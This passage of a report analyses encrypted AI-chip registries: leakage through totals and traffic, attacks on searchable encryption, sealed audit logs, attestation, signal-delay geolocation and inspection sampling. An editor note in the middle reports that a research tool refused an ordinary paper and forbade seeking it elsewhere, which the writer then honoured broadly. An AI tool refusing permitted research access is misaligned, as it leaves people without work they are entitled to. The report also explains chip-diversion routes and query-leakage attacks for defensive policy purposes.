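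The Brown design would limit how many searches an official could make, to prevent bulk collection. NRA-ILA objected that a government could still pick a certain number of owners each day, and that fear would make the rest comply. The objection is stronger for chips because they have so few owners. An inspector allowed 200 searches a month could look up one chip from each of the 200 owners and identify them all, even though most of the 10 million records would stay secret.

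Some people who wanted the data also had doubts. Megan Ranney, a doctor and public health professor who studies firearm injuries, told Brown Alumni Magazine that a gun registry might scare people away from buying guns legally. A chip registry could likewise push some buyers towards unregistered resellers, although this would be difficult for large companies that depend on warranties and technical support.

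### Why owners cannot have the right to leave

Kamara said the right to withdraw from the voluntary gun registry was "really important" to the senator's office. That right also limited the system, which could not trace a gun from a county outside the registry. Route Fifty's *Advanced encryption powers privacy-protecting gun registry* (2021) reports that the researchers regarded participation as a policy issue outside the scope of their work.

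In a compulsory chip registry, the same right would defeat the purpose, because the owners with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to use it. Suppose an owner has secretly resold 500 of its 50,000 chips. It could cooperate for years, then destroy its key when an investigator asks about one of the resold chips. The directory would still link the chip to the owner, because the custodians hold the key to the directory, but the records of where the chip was and when it moved would be unreadable.

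Backups only partly solve this. If an owner has given shares of its key to independent organisations, they can open its records without the owner's help. But an owner with a right to withdraw could order them to delete their shares. Without that right, the organisations become custodians in the sense used in the previous section, and the owner loses the control that made the gun registry attractive. A regulator therefore has to choose between letting owners withdraw and being able to rely on the backups.

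As a compromise, the law could let an owner leave once it had sold or scrapped all its chips and an inspector had confirmed this. Owners could also keep control of routine searches, while three of five custodians could open a record after a court order. Each owner would then know about ordinary queries but could not block a criminal investigation.

An international registry is different, because sovereign states can usually leave a treaty. Under the Brown design, a country could take its records offline in seconds. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and a chip registry could copy this by having custodians keep a departing country's key working during the notice period. The other members would have time to finish open investigations, and the notice itself would be a warning.

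### What became of the bill and the prototype

Wyden does not appear to have introduced the registry bill, which Brown Alumni Magazine still described as draft legislation in 2021. He has since backed other gun legislation, including a bill on the minimum age for buying guns (Office of Senator Wyden, 2025).

A later Senate bill, the *Gun Owner Registration Information Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would stop states and local governments from using federal money or data to keep gun registries, according to the Office of Senator Risch (2026). It was introduced on 25 February 2026 and referred to a committee. Wyden's plan relied on incentives for counties, so the bill would probably block it if it became law.

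No county is publicly known to have adopted the prototype. Kamara described it in 2021 as a proof of concept that needed more work before anyone could use it. The team had shown that searches were fast enough and computing costs low enough, but gun owners' main objection had not been about speed or cost.

---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I did not draw on S4. The researcher's note says the tool refused this paper and said not to seek it elsewhere, so I took the refusal to cover the Brown copy too. The prototype's figures, its parts and the semi-honest limit come from your brief and have no marker. The OPRF steps are my own substitute for the paper's protocol, and the leakage passage describes structured encryption in general. If the paper is cleared for use, those passages should be checked against it and expanded.*

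## What can be learned from the answers and from the traffic?

An encrypted registry can work as designed and still expose an owner's holdings. The asker may learn more from a correct answer than the regulator intended, and an observer who cannot read the messages may still learn from their size and timing. Better encryption can reduce what the traffic reveals, but it cannot limit what the asker learns from a correct answer.

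### Subtracting what you already know

Suppose a country has three chip owners, with 70,000, 45,000 and 5,000 chips, and the regulator publishes the national total of 120,000. Each owner can subtract its own chips from the total to learn how many the other two hold together. The largest owner gets 50,000, and the owner with 45,000 gets 75,000. If the owner with 45,000 also knows that one of the other two is small, it can use 75,000 as an estimate of the largest owner's holding, which is only 7% too high.

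Statistical offices face this problem when they publish business surveys. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting such tables, describes three rules for deciding when a total is unsafe to publish:

- The minimum frequency rule withholds a total with too few contributors, usually fewer than three.
- The dominance rule withholds a total if the few largest contributors make up more than a set share of it.
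- The p% rule withholds a total if what remains after removing the two largest contributors is less than p% of the largest.

The national total passes the minimum frequency rule because it has three contributors. It fails the p% rule if p is 10, because the remaining 5,000 chips are only 7% of 70,000. The guide recommends the p% rule over a dominance rule based on the two largest firms, which tends to withhold too much. It also advises keeping p secret, since anyone who knows p can use the totals that pass to narrow their estimates.

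Withholding one country's figure is often not enough to hide it. If the regulator publishes a regional total of 900,000 and figures for the other countries that add up to 780,000, anyone can work out the missing 120,000. The regulator then has to withhold a second country's figure. These extra gaps add up quickly. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of the 3.6 million figures in a major American employment survey are withheld. It also warns that a state's own publications, combined with the federal ones, could undo the protection of another state's data. An international chip registry would have the same weakness if each member government published its own figures.

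Totals also reveal changes. If the national total rises from 120,000 in March to 128,000 in April, and a newspaper reports that one company has just opened a data centre, readers can infer that the company received about 8,000 chips. Calculating both totals by secure multiparty computation would not prevent this, because the correct totals themselves reveal the increase.

### Sixteen limit tests

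A zero-knowledge proof that an owner is within its limit reveals one yes-or-no answer. If the regulator may choose a new limit each time, it can find the exact holding by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For example, if the regulator knows only that an owner has between 0 and 65,535 chips, it needs 16 answers to learn that the owner has exactly 50,000.

| Test | Answer | Remaining range |
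|---|---|---|
| At most 32,767? | No | 32,768 to 65,535 |
| At most 49,151? | No | 49,152 to 65,535 |
| At most 57,343? | Yes | 49,152 to 57,343 |
| At most 53,247? | Yes | 49,152 to 53,247 |

Twelve more tests leave 50,000 as the only possible total. The 16 answers together disclose the total, although no single proof does. The law or the owner's licence should therefore fix the limit, and the owner's software should reject requests to prove anything about a different limit.

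Lookups of single items add up in the same way. WhatsApp lets users check which of their contacts have accounts, so its server answers yes or no for any phone number. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, used these answers to look for every account in the world. They used their knowledge of how countries assign mobile numbers to cut the list of candidates from 646 billion to 63 billion. They then checked more than 100 million numbers an hour from one university server and five accounts, and found 3.5 billion users. WhatsApp did not effectively limit their lookups at the time, but the researchers later confirmed that it had fixed the problem.

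At that speed, someone could test all 10 billion plausible chip serial numbers in about four days. Hiding the queries from the server would not slow the search. The study also suggests that a list compiled this way stays useful for a long time, since about half the phone numbers in a Facebook leak disclosed in 2021 still had active WhatsApp accounts.

### Adding noise to a total

Differential privacy limits what published figures reveal by adding random noise to them. A method M satisfies it if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and for any published result x,

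P(M(D₁) = x) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) = x)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, any result is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely with a record as without it. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the record existed could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

The amount of noise needed depends on how much one record can change the answer. If a record is a single chip, adding or removing it changes the total by one, so a little noise is enough. An owner that wants to conceal a cluster of 10,000 chips needs much more noise, because the regulator must treat the whole cluster as one record. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, with a scale equal to the largest possible change divided by ε. If ε is 1, the scale is 10,000, and the published total will be within about 30,000 of the true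 total 95% of the time.

The table compares this error with the total. Its last column shows the error if the noise has to hide the 70,000-chip owner's entire holding.

| True total | Error when hiding a 10,000-chip cluster | Error when hiding a 70,000-chip owner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million (whole registry) | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 1 million (one region) | 3% | 21% |
| 120,000 (one country) | 25% | 175% |

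A noisy total for the whole registry would still be useful. A national total that could be anywhere from 90,000 to 150,000 would be much less useful, and hiding the largest owner would make it meaningless. The global total would also be less useful if one owner held a million chips, because hiding that owner would require noise of up to 3 million.

The protection also weakens with every release, because the privacy losses from successive answers add up (Seeman, Sexton and Pujol, 2023, *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*). Twelve monthly totals at ε = 1 give a combined ε of 12, which allows some results to be about 160,000 times as likely with the cluster as without it. Keeping the combined ε at 1 for the year would require each month's noise to be 12 times as large. Webb and colleagues use a different measure of privacy loss, under which the noise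 would need to be only about 3.5 times as large.

### When a few owners dominate

Business statistics have the same imbalance as chip ownership. Webb and colleagues give the example of Disneyland Resort in California, which has about 36,000 employees. Adding enough noise to hide its presence would ruin the region's employment figures.

Capping what each firm can contribute to a total reduces the noise needed. In an example from Seeman and colleagues, four retailers have 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 employees. With a cap of 10, the noise can be small, but the total falls from 1,020 to 30. Seeman and colleagues instead propose giving larger firms weaker protection, according to a published formula. Under one such formula, a firm with 150 employees has three times the privacy loss of a firm with 50. This suits statisticians, but in a chip registry it would give the least protection to the largest owners,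 which foreign intelligence services most want to watch.

Webb and colleagues object that policymakers would struggle to justify weaker guarantees for some firms. Their alternative obscures a firm's size within a band that widens with the square root of that size. It does not try to hide that a large firm exists, since everyone already knows that. With one setting they discuss, the band would be about 30 chips either way for an owner of 900 chips and about 265 either way for an owner of 70,000.

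This suits data centres, whose existence is often public. But a band of 265 would not hide a 10,000-chip cluster, and a wider band would make the totals inaccurate again. The conflict is unavoidable, because any total that is reliable to within a few thousand chips will show a change of 10,000.

Noise is also unsuitable for most of the regulator's own work, because checking a licence limit or finding 60 missing chips requires exact figures. The regulator would therefore add noise only to published statistics. NIST considers differential privacy relatively mature but says a lack of standards makes it harder to use well.

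An American registry might not be allowed to use it even there. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, covers the department's statistical bureaus. According to the Data Foundation's *DAO 216-26 Fact Sheet* (2026), the order states that noise "shall not be used for any statistical product" of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order does not name the export-control office, BIS, but BIS belongs to the same department. The Census Bureau's *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* (2023) announced plans to use differential privacy for statistics on businesses, but the bureau is now looking for other methods.

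Coarsening (publishing less detail) is the preferred method under the order, and agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) presents the change as a gain in accuracy but acknowledges that it can reduce the detail for small areas and groups. Many experts quoted in Brookings' *What's the noise?* expect agencies to withhold more data as a result.

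For chips, coarsening could mean rounding national totals to the nearest 50,000. The country with 120,000 chips would appear as 100,000. After the delivery of 8,000, it would appear as 150,000, so readers would learn that the total had passed 125,000 but not the size of the delivery. Rounding is easier to explain than noise, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on what someone with outside knowledge can deduce.

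### What an observer can see without a key

Other information leaks while the system is running. The server's operator, an intruder on the server, or a company that carries the network traffic might see it.

The size of a list can reveal a purchase. In the private set intersection described earlier, each scrambled serial number takes 32 bytes, so anyone who sees a 256-kilobyte upload can work out that it lists about 8,000 chips. The timing of an update can also identify the buyer. If 8,000 new entries arrive two days after a cargo flight lands in Johor, someone who knows which local company was expecting a shipment can guess who bought the chips.

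If a server can recognise repeated queries, as the encrypted gun registry's server could, it can tell that officials have returned to the same record. If the custodians then receive a request to decrypt something, an investigation has probably begun. A smuggler with a contact at the hosting company could use this pattern as a warning.

### Attacks on searchable encryption

Researchers have studied these patterns mostly in searchable encryption, which includes the structured encryption used in the gun registry. In a typical test, a server stores encrypted emails and a user searches them by keyword. The server can't read the keywords, but it sees which emails match each search. An attacker who already has copies of some of the emails tries to work out the keywords from these matches.

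Cash, Grubbs, Perry and Ristenpart showed in 2015 that simply counting matches can reveal which word a hidden search is for. If "merger" appears in 412 emails and no other word appears in exactly 412, a hidden search with 412 matches must be for "merger". Their attack then uses the number of emails that two searches have in common to identify more words.

Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz (2020), in *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks*, examined how much an attacker would have to know for such attacks to work. They also developed new attacks and tested them on collections that included emails from the energy company Enron.

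| Attack | Share of emails the attacker already has | Share of searches identified |
|---|---|---|
| Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu's 2012 attack | 70% | 5% |
| Cash and colleagues' original attack | 80%, plus some of the searches | 40% |
| Cash and colleagues' revised attack | 75% | 40% |
| Best new attack, words in many emails | 5% | about 70% |
| Best new attack, words in one or two emails | 100% | about 20% |

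Blackstone and colleagues conclude that the older attacks are mainly of theoretical interest, because an attacker would rarely have three-quarters of someone's private data. They consider their own attack practical when searches match many documents, but not when they match only a few. Two of the three, Kamara and Moataz, also helped design the gun registry, so they have some stake in structured encryption being usable, though they also published the strongest attacks in the table.

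Looking up one serial number matches at most one record, so an attacker learns nothing from counting matches. Searching for every chip at a site, or every chip of one model, could match thousands of records. For searches like these, 5% of the data was enough for an attack.

It is also less safe to assume that an attacker lacks the data when the records are about chips. Email users can keep their messages private, but chip manufacturers and distributors have their own lists of what they sold and where they sent it. A distributor that handled one chip in 20 would have data on 500,000 of the 10 million records. Still, the tests used emails and keywords, so the percentages may not carry over to chip records.

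Some attackers can add data as well as observe it. In another attack by Blackstone and colleagues, the attacker inserts 4 to 16 kilobytes of specially chosen files and can then identify the targeted search from the amount of data returned. This works even against systems that hide which files matched. Chip owners supply the registry's records, so an owner who colluded with the server's operator could try a similar attack. The manufacturers' signatures suggested earlier for list matching would also make it harder to insert invented chips.

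Later attacks target some of the defences. *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* (2026) summarises work by Oya and Kerschbaum, who found that repeated searches leak information even if the system hides which documents match. It also cites Xu and colleagues, who attacked systems designed to stop the server from linking new or deleted entries to other searches. Those systems still leaked information through the number of results and how often documents appeared together. More recent research covers attackers who watch only some of the time (*Peekaboo, I See Your Queries*, 2025) and searches by similarity rather than exact words (*More Than You Expect!*, 2026).

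### Padding, batches and fixed dates

Padding hides the size of an answer by adding dummy records. An owner might have 50,000 chips at ten sites, with 20,000 at the largest and 500 at the smallest. If every site search returns 20,000 records, the index grows from 50,000 entries to 200,000. At the gun registry prototype's speed of about 100 records a minute, retrieving the smallest site would take over three hours instead of five minutes. Rounding each answer up to the next power of two would at most double its size, but would still show roughly how big the site was.

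Blackstone and colleagues doubt that efficient forms of padding can stop these attacks completely. They describe newer schemes that hide the size of answers in other ways, but one of these schemes can omit some genuine results, which would be a serious fault in a search for missing chips.

Another defence is to combine several searches so that the server sees only the total amount of data returned. In tests with batches of four or more searches, an attacker that already had all the data identified at most 2% of the searches. An auditor could easily wait for five searches to accumulate, but a customs officer with a truck waiting at the border would need dummy searches or private information retrieval instead.

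Fixed reporting dates hide the time of a delivery. If all 200 owners uploaded exactly 5,000 entries on the first of each month, adding dummy entries as needed, an observer would learn nothing about individual purchases. The owners would upload 12 million entries a year, compared with the 3 million real purchases assumed earlier. The prototype's custodians would need about 37 days of computing to add them, while the faster OPRF version would take about 20 minutes.

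The delay is the more serious drawback. The registry could be a month out of date, and an owner that bought 20,000 chips would need four months to enter them all. A smuggler could move unregistered chips in that time. The regulator could require owners to enter large purchases immediately, but then every early upload would reveal a large purchase.

### Budgets that follow the owner

A query budget limits how many answers the registry gives. The tokens described earlier limit each inspector, but they do not stop two agencies from asking different questions about the same owner and pooling the answers. If one agency obtained the total for all owners in a country and another obtained the total for all but one, subtracting the second total from the first would reveal the excluded owner's holding.

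Budgets for totals and limit tests should therefore apply to each owner, no matter who asks. An owner might have to answer only one limit test a quarter, set at the limit in its licence. The regulator could publish a fixed set of totals on fixed dates and refuse requests for any others. These restrictions would sometimes obstruct a legitimate investigation, so a court or an independent inspectorate would need the power to approve exceptions.

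### Checking queries that nobody can see

Hiding queries from the server also makes misuse by the regulator harder to detect. In an ordinary database, an auditor can see from the log that an official has looked up a relative's employer 40 times. If the queries are blinded, the auditor can see that the official made 40 queries but not what they were about.

The simplest solution is to hide only the queries of buyers and foreign inspectors, and to record the regulator's queries in readable form. But then anyone who stole the log would learn whom the regulator suspected. A sealed log could avoid this by combining methods already described. It would suit the design that encrypts each record under its OPRF output, because nobody can read such a record without the custodians' help.

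1. A second body, such as an inspectorate, approves a case and the number of searches it may use. It does not need to see the serial numbers.
2. For each search, the officer sends the custodians the blinded serial number, H(x)ᵃ, and the case number. The officer also encrypts H(x) under a key that several auditors share.
3. The officer attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the blinded value and the encrypted one contain the same H(x). An extension of Schnorr's method can do this.
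4. The custodians check the proof and the approval, store the encrypted value in the log, and only then answer.
5. Each month the auditors choose some entries at random and decrypt them together. They ask the officer for each serial number, hash it to check that it matches, and compare it with the case file.

If an officer made 200 searches in a month, ten of them improper, and the auditors opened 20, they would have a 66% chance of finding at least one. Over three such months, the chance would be 96%. They would still have to recognise the search as improper, which would be difficult if the officer had attached it to a genuine case. A published count of approved searches, like the public log of sealed court orders described earlier, would let owners see whether the total was rising.

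The second body adds delay, so customs officers would probably need advance approval for a modest number of routine checks. It also has to be independent in practice, because an inspectorate that approves every request within a minute records who asked but does little to restrain them.

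## How would anyone know that the hidden records are true?

Suppose an owner commits to a list that places 50,000 chips in Malaysia, but 500 of them are running in Shanghai. The owner can still prove that its total is within its limit and that every listed site is in a permitted country. It can also reveal any entry the regulator picks and prove that it belongs to the committed list. All of these proofs would be valid, because cryptography can show that an answer follows from the records but not that the records are accurate.

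A readable list can also contain false records, but an official reading it might wonder why a small shop has 3,000 data-centre processors. Encryption removes this way of noticing false records. The regulator therefore needs evidence that the owner does not control, and the right evidence depends on how the record is wrong.

| Problem | Example | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | An owner invents a serial number to replace a chip it has sold | The manufacturer's signed list of chips made, or an inspection |
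| Omitted chip | An owner buys 50,000 chips and declares 49,500 | The manufacturer's list and signed records of each sale |
| Moved chip | An owner declares a chip correctly, then ships it abroad | Location checks and inspections |
| Copied identity | A device in Malaysia answers in the name of a chip in China | Inspections and tests of the hardware itself |

A true record can become false if the chips are later moved. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports a recent case in which Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed shipping them to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte's shipping record could have been accurate on the day of delivery.

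### Production records and signed transfers

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A manufacturer could sign the serial number and model of every chip it makes. An owner would then attach a zero-knowledge proof that each hidden serial number on its list has such a signature, which the owner could not do for an invented number.

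To find omitted chips, the regulator has to start from the manufacturers' lists. The one-time tags suggested earlier for catching borrowed chips would work here too. Manufacturers would submit a tag for every chip they have made, and owners would submit one for every chip they hold.

Suppose manufacturers have made 10,040,000 chips, owners have registered 10,000,000, and 9,990,000 tags appear on both lists. The regulator then knows that 50,000 chips were made but not registered, and that 10,000 registered chips match no chip on the manufacturers' list. Comparing the two totals would have shown a gap of only 40,000. Some of the 50,000 will be in warehouses, in transit or already scrapped, so the regulator needs to know who last had each one.

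A chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held an item, could supply this.

1. The manufacturer signs a record that names the chip and its first buyer, often a server maker.
2. At each later sale, the seller and the buyer both sign a transfer, which includes a hash of the previous record.
3. The seller remains responsible for the chip until the buyer signs.
4. The last buyer adds the chip to its declaration and proves that the hidden record ends an unbroken chain of signatures starting with the manufacturer's.

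The third rule gives every seller a reason to obtain a signature. The rule matters because AI chips often change hands several times. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling.

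A dishonest buyer can still sign for its chips and then send them elsewhere. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The chain of custody would then end with a company that no longer exists. The rules could make this harder by keeping the seller responsible until the chips pass a check at the buyer's site.

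Copying existing trade paperwork into the registry would be a poor substitute for these signatures. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three routes by which restricted chips probably reach China. Tom's Hardware (*Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*) reports that some high-value shipments in that data had no insurance, weight or freight figures and had suspiciously round import values. Some chips also travelled from Taiwan to Vietnam, whose testing facilities gave a plausible reason for the trip.

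Chips in transit are switched off, so evidence about them has to come from people or separate devices. American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

### Asking the chip to identify itself

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own identity or state. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip and certifies the matching public key. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a new random number to sign each time, so nobody can reuse an old answer. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that Google already uses a hardware-based method to confirm remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Nvidia gives each of its data-centre GPUs a certificate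 during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays a report by The Register.

Attestation stops an owner from counting a chip when it has only the serial number. However, it proves only that something with the chip's key has answered. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key. A small computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China.

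Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. To be useful, it would have to be almost as accurate at a much larger scale, because with an error rate of one in a thousand it would misidentify 10,000 of the 10 million chips in the illustrative registry.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

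A reply from a chip cannot travel faster than light, so the time it takes sets an upper limit on the chip's distance. If a server at a known location (a "landmark") receives a signed reply after a round trip of t seconds, then

distance ≤ c × t / 2

where c is 300,000 kilometres a second. A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 150 kilometres. Suppose a landmark in Johor, in southern Malaysia, receives a reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

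Light in optical fibre travels at only about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the real round trip to Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. A regulator could use this lower speed to tighten the limit from 300 to 200 kilometres, but a smuggler could then use a radio link to hide a chip beyond that limit.

An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early, so a chip can appear farther away than it is, but not nearer, unless someone has copied its key. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might come from a distant chip or a busy network. Each millisecond the chip spends preparing its answer adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance that the reply time allows. Each reply places the chip within a circle around the reference server that received it, and replies to several servers narrow its location to where the circles overlap. El Español's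 *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which summarises a report by IEEE Spectrum, describes using several such servers around the world.

CSET estimates that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not always from Singapore, since the centres of Johor Bahru and Singapore are only about 15 miles apart. The methods also cannot confirm that a chip is in the building named in the registry.

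IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considered delay-based schemes the most promising approach and proposed combining one with a central chip registry. Satellite positioning works less well because its signals do not reliably penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips and an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

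CSET's 2026 study compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mailed-in chips, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, partly because the delay checks have serious limitations.

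The main limitation is that a chip must be powered and connected to respond to a landmark. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong. No landmark could detect them. Some data centres also stay off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, suggests on-site audits for those.

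When a chip does not answer, it is hard to tell why. If 2% of an owner's 50,000 chips are switched off for repairs at any given time, 1,000 will not answer, which is enough to conceal 500 diverted ones. The regulator could require every chip to answer at least once every three months and inspect those that do not.

Even a perfect location check would not identify the chip's user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

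### Checking locations without building a new list

Ordinary location checks would recreate the readable inventory, because the operator of the landmarks would learn each chip's identity and approximate location. A commitment could prevent this.

1. The landmark sends a random number, and the chip signs it.
2. The owner's server adds a second random number to the signature, hashes the two together and returns only the hash.
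3. The landmark signs a receipt with the hash and the delay.
4. The owner later proves in zero knowledge that each hash contains a valid signature from a chip on its list, and that no chip answered twice.

The owner cannot calculate the hash until it has the chip's signature, so the delay still limits how far away the chip can be. The regulator learns how many declared chips answered from the region, but not which ones. This is only a sketch. The last step would take far more computation than a proof about a total, because it has to include a signature check for every chip.

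### Nvidia's current position

Transformer reported that in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that the company resisted endorsing the Chip Security Act. In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had told him privately that it could locate its chips (Βλαχάκης, 2026, *NVIDIA*). On 3 December, headlines in CafeF reported that Huang had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China.

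The tracking requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November applies to foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware. The tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to assess the location of chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but offers cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore can't provide attestation for the Hopper H100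 and H200, a large group of chips that smugglers have wanted. The H100 demonstration suggests that the gap is in the software rather than the hardware.

Nvidia has given no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalties for customers that fail to comply. Nvidia could sign a statement about each chip and give it to the chip's owner, which would add it to its own committed records. A regulator could then use the evidence without holding Nvidia's readable list of its customers' chips.

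### Combining signed claims from many chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, flexHEG, that would build the checking into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which could observe everything that enters or leaves the chip. The guarantee processor would sign claims about the chip with a private key, and would erase the key if anyone tried to open the enclosure.

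These processors could also combine their claims. In one example from Petrie and colleagues, many devices report how much computation each contributed to training a model, and together they certify that the total was below a limit without revealing the exact figure. For a registry, 50,000 guarantee processors could each sign a claim about their chip's location. One of them would check and count the signatures, then give the regulator only a signed statement that at least 49,000 of the owner's declared chips are in Malaysia.

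The owner could use a zero-knowledge proof to produce a similar statement about its total, but the proof would start from figures that the owner entered, whereas flexHEG takes them from the devices. With flexHEG, though, the regulator has to trust that nobody, even with a government's resources, can open an enclosure undetected. Petrie and colleagues add that all parties would need to monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and processors. They are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

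FlexHEG could also limit how long a diverted chip stays useful, because the guarantee processors could stop a chip from running unless it installs a firmware update about every three months. None of this helps with chips that have no guarantee processor, and no chip in data centres today has one.

### How many chips should inspectors check?

Inspectors can check a committed list by drawing entries at random. As with the missile silos, a public source of random numbers would choose the leaves so that neither side could influence the draw. The owner opens those leaves, and the inspectors go to each site, read the serial number and request an attestation from the chip.

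Inspectors have to give owners short notice of a visit. The House version of the Chip Security Act lists "periodic on-site audits" as one acceptable security mechanism, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner could prepare for inspections at predictable times. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, since an owner with a month's warning could borrow chips to fill its empty racks.

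If a share f of the entries is false, inspectors who check n entries at random will find nothing wrong with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, the formula used earlier for catching an exchange's omissions. With 5% false, inspectors making 60 checks will find at least one false entry about 95% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 5%.

| Share of entries that are false | False entries among 10 million | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
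|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 45% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 26% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 6% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the registry, so inspection is a practical way to detect widespread falsification. Small clusters are much harder to find. If 750 chips are missing, roughly the number that triggers the November export rule, the regulator would need about 40,000 random checks across the whole registry. If it suspects one owner with 50,000 chips, 199 checks of that owner's list would be enough.

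The number of checks to plan for depends on what share of chips are smuggled, which is disputed. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, which would be 4.5% of the illustrative registry. Nvidia puts the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Court cases cover only detected smuggling, so the two figures measure different things. Random inspections could help settle the question. If 600 checks found no false entries, the regulator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of the declared entries were false.

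The formula assumes that each check is an independent draw. Inspectors would prefer to check many chips at each of a few sites, which saves travel but can make most of the checks redundant. Suppose all the false entries are at 5% of the sites, and every entry at those sites is false. If inspectors check 20 chips at each of three random sites, they make 60 checks but have only a 14% chance of finding a false entry.

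Dummy records cause a smaller difficulty. An owner that pads 50,000 chip records with dummies to fill a tree of 65,536 leaves would have to open a dummy about once in every four draws. Inspectors would need about 79 draws to reach 60 real chips, and they could use the proportion of dummies to estimate the owner's total to within about 6,000 chips.

### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors could check all 10 million entries in the registry, find every one correct, and still miss a warehouse full of undeclared chips, because those chips have no entries. They therefore have to sample from other sources as well. They can draw serial numbers from the manufacturers' production records and ask where those chips are, or pick chips from the racks at a declared site and look them up in the registry.

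Neither method directly reveals an undeclared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding undeclared computing as a separate task from checking declared computing. A state would have to show that no one in its territory has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A chain of custody makes the problem easier. If every chip has had a recorded holder since it left the factory, a hidden data centre can contain only chips that somebody has reported as lost, scrapped or located elsewhere. Those reports are entries in the registry, so inspectors can sample them. The rules should therefore require proof, such as the return of the damaged part, before an owner can write off a chip. A chain of custody works only if every manufacturer takes part. A treaty registry that left out China's domestic chipmakers, for example,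 would reveal little about China's total.

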